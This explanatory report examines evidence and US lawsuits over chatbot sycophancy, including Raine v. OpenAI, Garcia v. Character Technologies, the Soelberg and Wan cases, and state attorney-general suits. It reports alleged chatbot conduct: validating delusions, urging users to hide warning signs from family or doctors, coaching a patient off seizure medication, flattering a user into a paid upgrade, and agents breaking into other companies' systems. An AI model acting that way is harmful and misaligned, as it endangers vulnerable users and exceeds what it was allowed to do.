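A Danish study found more cases by looking for a wider range of harm. Among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, 38 had records suggesting that a chatbot had worsened delusions, suicidal thoughts, an eating disorder or another problem, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls this "the tip of the iceberg" because the count includes only cases that staff happened to write down. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but told the Harvard Gazette that it never came (*what to make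 of ai psychosis*, 2026). Both may be right, since a problem can be common enough to matter among hundreds of millions of users and still be rare in any one clinic.

There is fairly persuasive evidence that chatbots can reinforce delusions in people who are already ill or becoming ill, though it lacks a controlled comparison. There is very little evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. According to Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI*, a Lancet Psychiatry review of 20 media reports, led by Hamilton Morrin, left open whether they do. The evidence on suicide is even weaker and consists mostly of individual cases and allegations in lawsuits. Diel and colleagues found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms.

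### The study that would settle it

A large randomized trial could show whether sycophancy causes severe injury. Researchers could give half the participants a less agreeable version of a chatbot and the other half the version already on sale, since it would be unethical to make a chatbot more flattering to see who falls ill. All participants would agree in advance to let an independent team check their medical records for a year or more. If the group with the less agreeable version had fewer psychotic episodes or suicide attempts, the difference would be due to the change in the model, because participants were assigned at random.

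Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that three in 10,000 users of the candid version have a first psychotic episode within a year, and that flattery raises that number by half. The trial would need about 260,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only a developer has that many users. It could form the two groups through its usual A/B tests, but it doesn't hold the participants' health records.

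A trial among patients who have already had an episode could be much smaller. If 20 percent would relapse with the candid version and 30 percent with the flattering one, about 300 patients in each group would be enough. This trial would test the better-supported claim that flattery makes existing illness worse, but it would not settle whether flattery can make a healthy person ill.

### From an average to one death

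Even a perfect trial would leave a bereaved family with an unanswered question. Suppose that a trial follows two groups of a million people for a year, and that 150 die by suicide in the group with the flattering chatbot and 100 in the group with the candid one. The flattering chatbot has caused at least 50 additional deaths. But nothing in the result shows which of the 150 people would have lived. If the chatbot never prevented a death, the chance that it caused any particular one is

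(150 − 100) / 150 = 33 percent

If the chatbot also saved some people, the figure is higher. For example, it might have caused 80 of the 150 deaths and prevented 30 others, which would produce the same totals. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because each person uses only one of the two chatbots.

Conversely, findings about groups do not rule out harm to individuals. A trial could find no average difference because the chatbot harmed a few people and helped as many others. Similarly, a low rate of psychosis among hospital patients does not show that a particular patient's chatbot was harmless.

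Evidence about whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death has to come from that person's life. Transcripts can show whether a belief or plan existed before the chatbot endorsed it, and whether the person acted soon afterward. Medical records and relatives can describe other pressures, such as an earlier illness or a recent loss. Such evidence can make one explanation much more likely than another, and courts use it to decide causation. But a transcript records only what the person typed, so a user who hid earlier suicidal thoughts from everyone may seem to have had none before the conversation began.

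## Whether courts will hold developers liable

As of early December 2026, no court has found a developer liable for a chatbot's sycophancy. Families and users have filed dozens of suits, but most rulings so far concern preliminary matters, such as whether a case may go forward or which court should hear it. The suit that produced the most important ruling ended in a settlement.

When a headline reports that a suit against a chatbot company "can proceed", the plaintiff has usually won only the chance to prove her case. A defendant usually begins by asking the judge to throw the case out, through a motion to dismiss or, in California's state courts, a demurrer. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The defendant can then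 ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide.

A plaintiff who claims strict product liability must persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Any plaintiff may have to overcome free speech and Section 230 defenses, and must show that the design was defective or careless and that it caused the injury. Raine v. OpenAI, brought by Adam Raine's parents, raises nearly all of these issues.

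### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answers

The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's darkest thoughts, presented itself as the listener who knew him best, and urged him to keep warning signs from his family. They blame five features of GPT-4o: a memory that stored personal details, a human-like manner, "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping the conversations, and that Altman bypassed safety procedures to speed up the model's release in May 2024.

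The complaint contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over the design and one over the lack of warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The others are for unfair competition, wrongful death and "survival", which lets the family pursue claims that Adam could have brought himself. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

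In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said he had breached its terms of use, had been referred to help more than 100 times and, as Bloomberg Law reports, had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. In a statement published in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company added that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

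Each part of OpenAI's answer serves a different purpose. The earlier suicidal thoughts bear on causation, and the referrals bear on whether the design and warnings were adequate. The breach of terms supports an argument that Adam misused the product. But manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse that they can foresee, and OpenAI's own estimate that more than a million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent makes such use hard to call unforeseeable. (It published that estimate six months after he died, so the family would have to show what it knew earlier.)

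### Whether a chatbot is a product

If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines can win without proving that OpenAI was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the usual legal definition of a product covers physical goods sold for use or consumption. The definition can extend to intangible things such as electricity if they are distributed and used much like physical goods. It doesn't cover services, even when companies sell them.

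The leading chatbot ruling came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Such defects included the lack of age checks and the lack of a way to report problems.

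It is unclear where sycophancy falls under this rule. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister is poisoning her, and it agrees. She could sue over the sentence that confirmed her suspicion, which would be a complaint about expression, or over the developer's training, which made the model endorse almost any accusation and would be a complaint about design. The chatbot's sentence would be her main evidence in both cases.

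In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would limit product liability to physical goods. His objection is stronger against claims about sycophancy than against claims about age checks, since a court can see that an app lacks an age check without reading any conversations.

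Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google, which had licensed technology from Character Technologies, hired its founders and supplied it with computing power. One theory was that Google had made a component of the defective product. Goldman worries that this theory could expose any company to liability if others build its model into their own chatbots. If other courts accepted the theory, a developer could be liable for a flattering companion chatbot even if a smaller firm sold it.

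A California judge reached the opposite conclusion about social media. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on claims that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted children. She rejected the product claims for three reasons, which apply unevenly to chatbots:

- The platforms are not tangible or closely comparable to tangible goods. ChatGPT is no more tangible than Instagram.
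- Courts judge a design partly by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is difficult when nobody has clearly defined what the product is for. This is an even greater problem for a general-purpose assistant, though less so for a chatbot sold as a companion.
- The platforms tailor what they show to each person, so their dealings with users look more like a continuing course of conduct than the sale of a uniform item. ChatGPT's answers also vary from user to user, but the same trained model produces them.

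Kuhl distinguished an earlier case in which a California court had applied product liability to an aviation chart that omitted the highest land near an airport. Every pilot who used that chart faced the same error. The April 2025 update resembles the chart in this respect, since OpenAI gave everyone a model with the same excessive tendency to agree.

Other courts have disagreed with Kuhl. In a suit over drug sales on Snapchat, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue, according to SCOCAblog, which argues for treating platform features as products. The federal court handling similar social media cases decides feature by feature. A plaintiff's chances on this point therefore depend heavily on the court, and no California appeals court has settled the question for chatbots.

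In Florida, OpenAI is contesting lawsuits by victims' families and survivors of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. Field (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in October to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and OpenAI moved to dismiss again in late November, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026). These suits concern help with a crime more than flattery, but a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would also help OpenAI in the sycophancy cases. The judge does not have to follow Conway's ruling, because one federal trial court's decisions do not bind another.

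Plaintiffs who lose on this point can still win by proving negligence. Kuhl allowed the negligence claims against the social media companies, and one of them went to trial as K.G.M. v. Meta. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, though it never considered the product claims. *Product Liability Cases To Watch* (Field, 2026) counts this as one of two trial defeats for social media companies that spring. The verdict doesn't bind any court in a chatbot case, and features such as endless feeds differ from conversation. But it shows that a jury can hold a technology company responsible for a harmful design without relying on strict liability.

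### Free speech and Section 230

Chatbots harm people mainly through words, and the First Amendment protects much harmful speech. Kuhl's ruling describes two California cases that show the limits of that protection. In 1988 a court dismissed a suit over a suicide that the family blamed on a song, because the singer and record company had not directed the music toward causing any listener's imminent death. In 1975 the state's highest court held a radio station liable for a fatal car crash after it broadcast a contest that sent listeners racing through city streets for cash. Although the station had used only words, it had created an unreasonable physical risk to attract an audience.

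Like the song, a chatbot cannot force anyone to act. But the musicians released the same song to everyone and knew nothing about the young man who heard it, while a chatbot writes its answer for one person, sometimes just after he has said he is in danger. If the developer also made the chatbot agreeable to bring users back, plaintiffs can compare the developer to the station that put listeners at risk to win an audience.

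Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. She allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the company could have raised the defense again later. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, and the parties agreed to settle before an appeals court could review it.

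Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because words are speech whoever or whatever produces them. He also cites an Illinois ruling that rejected claims over the allegedly addictive game platform Roblox. The judge reasoned that calling Roblox addictive meant only that it was good at drawing players in, and that expression does not lose protection because it is effective. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot that people enjoy because it agrees with them.

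Goldman is probably right that chatbot answers are speech in the ordinary sense, but this does not make them immune from liability, since fraud and negligent medical advice also consist of words. Much may depend on whether a court would be punishing the answers themselves or the company's conduct. If a court ruled that ChatGPT should have told a man his theory was nonsense, it would come close to dictating an opinion. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to argue instead that OpenAI released a model without testing whether it endorses delusions, because a verdict on that conduct would leave the company free to choose how to fix the problem.

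The Florida State University suits may produce the next ruling on the First Amendment defense. In October 2026, the widow of one victim argued that the defense does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Section 230 is probably a weaker defense, because it covers only content supplied by others, and the developer's own model generates the answers. Kuhl held that Section 230 did not bar the negligence claims against the social media companies, because those claims concerned the companies' own design features. She also noted that a service can be liable for its own speech.

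The defense might still cover part of an answer, such as a passage copied from a website. A developer could also argue that a sycophantic chatbot merely repeats what the user has said. But when a man writes that his neighbors are spying on him and the chatbot replies that he is right to trust his instincts, the chatbot has added an endorsement, and the endorsement causes the harm. Conway's ruling did not settle how Section 230 applies to chatbots, and courts have barely addressed the question.

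### Whether the design was defective

California courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-benefit test weighs a design's risks against its benefits, considering the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

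Plaintiffs cite sycophancy under both tests. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) quotes the estate's argument that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions". OpenAI could reply that most people know chatbots make mistakes, but a user who expects occasional errors may not expect them to confirm his existing beliefs so consistently.

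The risk-benefit test is a better fit for the evidence about training. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had safer alternatives, such as giving users' ratings less weight, testing for sycophancy before release or keeping an earlier version. These changes would have left most of ChatGPT's useful abilities intact. OpenAI would probably answer that a warm, encouraging manner helps many people and that a blunter model might discourage some of them from seeking help. No large trial has compared the two styles, so both sides would have to rely on experts' conclusions from short experiments.

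The April 2025 update is important evidence, but its use depends on when the injury happened. Adam Raine died before the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. In his last weeks he was probably using the March version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update. OpenAI can argue that it restored the March version because that version was more balanced. The family can reply that Altman had included the March version among the updates he called too sycophantic, and that the withdrawal shows how quickly OpenAI could change the model's manner when it wanted to.

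California generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix their products. The state's highest court held in 1974 that this bar does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines could therefore use the withdrawal to support a strict liability claim if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

In cases over later injuries, the update is most useful as proof of what OpenAI knew. By May 2, 2025, the company had publicly acknowledged that the model's excessive validation could raise mental health concerns. Soelberg died three months later. A failure-to-warn claim depends on whether the company knew or should have known of the danger. OpenAI would have difficulty denying that it knew of this one in general terms, but it could still argue that it did not foresee violence.

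OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Whether a duty exists also matters in the suicide cases. In 1988 the California Supreme Court refused to hold a church's pastors liable for the suicide of a young man they had counseled, because counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT with the pastors. The Raines would answer that they accuse ChatGPT of making their son's condition worse, not merely of failing to rescue him.

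Some plaintiffs cite a criminal law to establish negligence. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim can itself count as negligence. Four of eight early suits against OpenAI allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and one of these also alleges manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Proving that the conduct was deliberate, which ordinary negligence does not require, is a serious obstacle because a model has no legally recognized intentions and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die.

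### Whether it caused the injury

Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the outcome of the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on causation and the facts of each case. California law requires the defendant's conduct to have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, but it need not have been the only or main cause.

A careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if a healthier man would have been unhurt. Similarly, if ChatGPT made Adam Raine's death substantially more likely, his earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI has cited, do not excuse the company. They help its defense only if the jury concludes from them that he would probably have died anyway. The family would have to compare what he wrote before and after ChatGPT's responses, and explain why its more than 100 referrals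 to help did not outweigh the alleged encouragement.

Statistics alone are unlikely to prove such a case. A plaintiff must show a probability of causation above 50 percent. In the hypothetical trial, where 150 users of the flattering chatbot and 100 users of the candid one died, the probability that flattery caused any given death in the first group was only 33 percent. If flattery never prevents a death, it would have to more than double the risk for a family to win on the figures alone. Some courts have applied this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. Transcripts and other evidence about the individual can raise the probability in a particular case.

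Suicide raises a further difficulty because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own independent act, which can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Exceptions include cases in which the defendant's conduct brought on the mental state that led to the death. Plaintiffs who allege that a chatbot caused or worsened psychosis are trying to bring their cases within these exceptions.

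The two suits over the Soelberg deaths show how much can depend on which injury a plaintiff sues over. First County Bank, the executor for Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, sued OpenAI in state court over her killing. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the estate's suit because the state case covered the same ground. Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that GPT-4o might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused only one of the deaths, and that OpenAI might have known of only one of the risks, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether either claim was sound.

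Defendants usually look for other causes of the harm in the victim's life, which can be painful for the family. Before the next round of social media trials, the companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. A family that sues a chatbot developer is likely to face similar scrutiny of medical records, schoolwork and private quarrels.

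A recent suit may avoid this problem but faces another. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no conflict at home. If this is accurate, OpenAI can't point to earlier risk factors as it does with Adam Raine. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents allege that over three months ChatGPT led him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism, and reinforced harmful ideas about life and death. But courts are especially reluctant to restrict discussion of philosophy, and much of the alleged harm came through it. The family's stronger allegations are that ChatGPT knew his age and did nothing to alert his parents after he asked about ending his life.

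The need to prove one person's injury is also a reason to watch the consumer protection suits that eight states filed in October 2026. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes these suits.

### Advice that requires a license

The suit closest to medical malpractice concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents, who sued OpenAI on October 27, allege that GPT-4o designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures, encouraged her at times to hide this from her doctors, and reassured her when she described worrying symptoms. A medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, The New York Times found that she expressed concern about the plan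 at least 158 times.

The facts resemble those of the hypothetical doctor who doubles an opioid dose because his patient asks. Wan wanted to stop taking a drug that she feared was affecting her speech in job interviews, and the chatbot allegedly helped her do it. Her neurologist told the Times that he would not have considered reducing her dose, and that advising her to stop the drug would have been malpractice. A court would therefore have a fairly clear standard of care to apply, which most sycophancy cases lack.

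The parents also accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. Soelberg's estate makes a similar claim about psychology, and the insurer Nippon Life has done so about law. Such a claim could persuade a court to judge ChatGPT's advice as it would judge a doctor's, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advice was bad and caused harm. In 1926, New York's highest court held that a practitioner's lack of a license did not by itself show that he had treated a patient negligently, although it would hold him to the standards of licensed practitioners.

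The suit also makes a more specific argument about design. OpenAI's Model Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The complaint contends that the company "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The comparison is a good way to show that a safer design was feasible, but not that a total ban on prescription advice would be better, since many people ask chatbots harmless and useful questions about their medicines.

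OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it no longer offers. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13, about a day after she died. The removal may reduce the need for a court order to change the product, but it is no defense to a claim for damages over a death that had already happened.

A chatbot can also harm users by reassuring them, even if it never tells them to do anything dangerous. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

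### Where the cases stand

| Case | Main allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A companion chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. |
| Raine v. OpenAI | GPT-4o encouraged a teenager's suicide | Pending in the coordinated California proceeding |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | GPT-4o reinforced the delusions that led Soelberg to kill his mother | Pending in the coordinated California proceeding |
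| Lyons v. OpenAI | GPT-4o reinforced the delusions that led to Soelberg's suicide | A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April 2026 |
| Florida State University suits | ChatGPT helped or encouraged a gunman | OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended suits in November 2026 |
| Habib v. OpenAI | ChatGPT led a 15-year-old toward suicide | Filed in October 2026 |
| Wan v. OpenAI | GPT-4o advised a patient to stop an essential medicine | Filed in October 2026 |

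Most of the suits against OpenAI are part of, or will probably join, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 in San Francisco. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together 12 of them in February. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order set no trial date and paused all the cases until a trial judge was in place, including any further arguments over whether the claims were legally sound. This delayed the Raines, whose suit was the oldest, but coordination should spare the plaintiffs from having to obtain the same documents from OpenAI separately in each case.

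In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly Tech Justice Law Project, helped file three more suits, the Habib suit and one each for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Hill and Works, who are now recovering, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. They can testify about what they believed and why, which may make causation easier to prove than in a case that rests on transcripts alone. The group expects all three suits to join the coordinated proceeding. That may make the proceeding less uniform, because the original cases concern GPT-4o and Habib was still using ChatGPT two months after OpenAI removed that model from the app.

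One court has ordered OpenAI to act, although it did not find the company liable. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. A San Francisco judge quickly ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A judge can issue such an order quickly because it concerns one account and an immediate danger. An order to make a model less sycophantic for all users would require the court to decide how much agreement is too much.

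Many of the other cases may end in settlement, as the Character.AI cases did. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms. This spared the families a trial and years of possible appeals, while the companies avoided a verdict. But no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling on products and speech. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they are free to reject it.

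## What regulators and legislatures demand

Unlike families who sue over a chatbot, state attorneys general and legislatures usually do not have to prove that it injured a particular person. They could therefore in principle act against flattery that only wastes people's time or distorts their judgment. At least 12 US states have sued OpenAI, and most of their complaints accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it. But the orders these states seek and the laws that legislatures have passed mostly concern children, users in crisis and what companies tell the public about safety.

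### Florida's complaint and motion

The Florida Attorney General's complaint of June 1, 2026 describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI built to make money. It alleges that ChatGPT draws users into longer conversations by affirming whatever they tell it and avoiding saying no, and that these conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead some users to subscribe.

The complaint's main example is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break modern encryption. It allegedly told him that he needed the paid version to work the theory out fully, and he upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent. The episode links flattery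 directly to a sale, but one sale isn't enough to show that OpenAI designed the model to sell upgrades this way.

Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is often right, and the ratio does not show how often it was wrong. The complaint also cites the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, which could not show whether heavy use of ChatGPT made people lonelier. And it connects the death of Adam Raine with OpenAI's admission that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous", but Raine died before OpenAI released that update.

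Florida must also persuade a court that sycophancy was a design choice. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI introduced sycophancy as a feature in 2025, but research on open models suggests that much of it emerges during ordinary training without anyone intending it. Florida's case is stronger if OpenAI chose to release a model it knew had this tendency and keep it available.

Most of the complaint's ten counts resemble the claims in private suits, including negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance. The consumer protection counts are better suited to challenging everyday flattery. Under Florida law, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Florida's courts must also give great weight to the views of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has long held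 that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. If flattering answers led a million Floridians to spend $20 each on ideas that a candid chatbot would have talked them out of, the state could sue over the combined $20 million, even though each person's loss would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

Florida's complaint cites everyday failures, such as invented court decisions and bad tax advice, as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, but most of its examples of harm from agreeable answers are suicides, killings, delusions and troubled teenagers. Its list of unfair practices includes features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and false displays of human emotion, but it does not name sycophancy. Florida seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and court orders against the listed practices and against misrepresenting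 ChatGPT's risks.

On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI before any trial. According to WPTV (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- Develop new models only with safeguards and approval from independent third parties.
- Keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT.
- Obtain a parent's verified consent before collecting data from anyone under 13.
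- Stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and warn users of its risks at every login.
- Stop letting ChatGPT present itself as having feelings, consciousness or the capacity to think, which would include a ban on first-person language.
- Stop using "conversation prolongation" to solicit further engagement.

Unlike most other official demands, the last two orders would change how ChatGPT talks to healthy adults, but neither would stop it from flattering them. ChatGPT could still call a user's mediocre novel brilliant without using the word "I" or inviting him to send another chapter. The order against prolonging conversations concerns engagement-driven design, and a chatbot can be sycophantic without being designed that way.

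The same order could also discourage useful questions. When a chatbot asks a woman what she would live on if her friend's restaurant failed, it prolongs the conversation, but for her benefit. A court would have to distinguish such questions from hooks meant to keep her talking, perhaps by looking at why OpenAI trained the model to ask them. The ban on first-person language is easier to enforce, but it would affect almost every conversation. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT rischia lo stop*, the motion would in practice ban the service if granted as written.

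Companies facing an injunction can normally insist on proof of irreparable harm. Florida argues that it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, because its consumer law expressly authorizes injunctions. But much of its motion concerns OpenAI's autonomous agents, which had recently broken into other companies' systems. A judge could find the motion persuasive about the agents and still refuse to regulate how ChatGPT talks to users.

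OpenAI's reply also focused on the agents. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had suspended training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules. OpenAI has tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. As far as the public record shows, the court had not ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

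Florida prosecutors are also criminally investigating OpenAI after reading the chat logs of the gunman at Florida State University. The investigation concerns help with violence, so even a conviction would do little to clarify developers' accountability for flattery.

### The suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that suing separately lets the attorneys general put their cases before local juries. With Florida's suit, nine state courts may consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions.

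The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it knew otherwise. In support, they cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to build dependence. Idaho also alleges in its complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, that this "deepened trust and dependence" increased engagement, the collection of personal data and revenue from subscribers and advertisers.

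Arizona also treats sycophancy as something that OpenAI deceptively hid. Its complaint says the company concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Zweifel-Keegan describes this as a claim of deception by omission. The state would have to show roughly the following:

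1. ChatGPT tends to agree with its users even when they are wrong.
2. OpenAI knew this and did not tell them.
3. The fact was material, meaning that it could affect whether people use ChatGPT or how far they trust it.
4. OpenAI intended consumers to rely on the omission.

Arizona's consumer fraud law applies even if an omission misled or damaged no one. The state could therefore sue on behalf of a man who enjoyed hearing his mediocre novel praised and doesn't know anything went wrong. Of the state suits, Arizona's comes closest to covering everyday flattery of adults.

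OpenAI has a good defense against the concealment claim, because it published two posts about sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and newspapers around the world covered them. Arizona can reply that few users read company blogs, that the posts described a fault OpenAI claimed to have corrected, and that the app itself contained no warning. Arizona will also find "uniquely" hard to prove, since Cheng and colleagues found that models from several developers sided with users far more often than people did.

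Even if Arizona wins, the natural remedy for hiding a fact is to disclose it. A notice that ChatGPT tends to agree with people would cost little to add, but users could easily ignore it. Those who read it would still have to guess which praise was undeserved.

Several of the states use other laws that apply mainly to particular groups:

- Montana's privacy law bars companies from using a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of a service without consent. This could cover flattery that keeps a teenager talking. But a parent has to consent only for younger children, so a company may be able to obtain a teenager's own consent with a button.
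- Arkansas adds claims for negligence, public nuisance and defective design, as well as claims under a state law that protects the personal data of children and teenagers.
- Iowa asks for higher penalties over harm to older residents. It also has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states seek civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could halt some advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. None of the reported requests would limit how often ChatGPT may endorse a user's mistake, or require OpenAI to measure how often it does.

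OpenAI's response was mostly about teenagers. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would continue to improve them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. An average this low does not rule out a serious problem among heavy users. If 95 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 5 percent used it for 100 minutes, the average would still be 14.5 minutes.

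OpenAI also said it wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position is self-interested, but it is a fair criticism of the suits as a way to reduce sycophancy, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals.

### The states that followed

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California and Oregon sued in November. Flattery is a major part of Oregon's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's pursuit of growth led it to make ChatGPT's answers overly affirming and "calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear", according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*.

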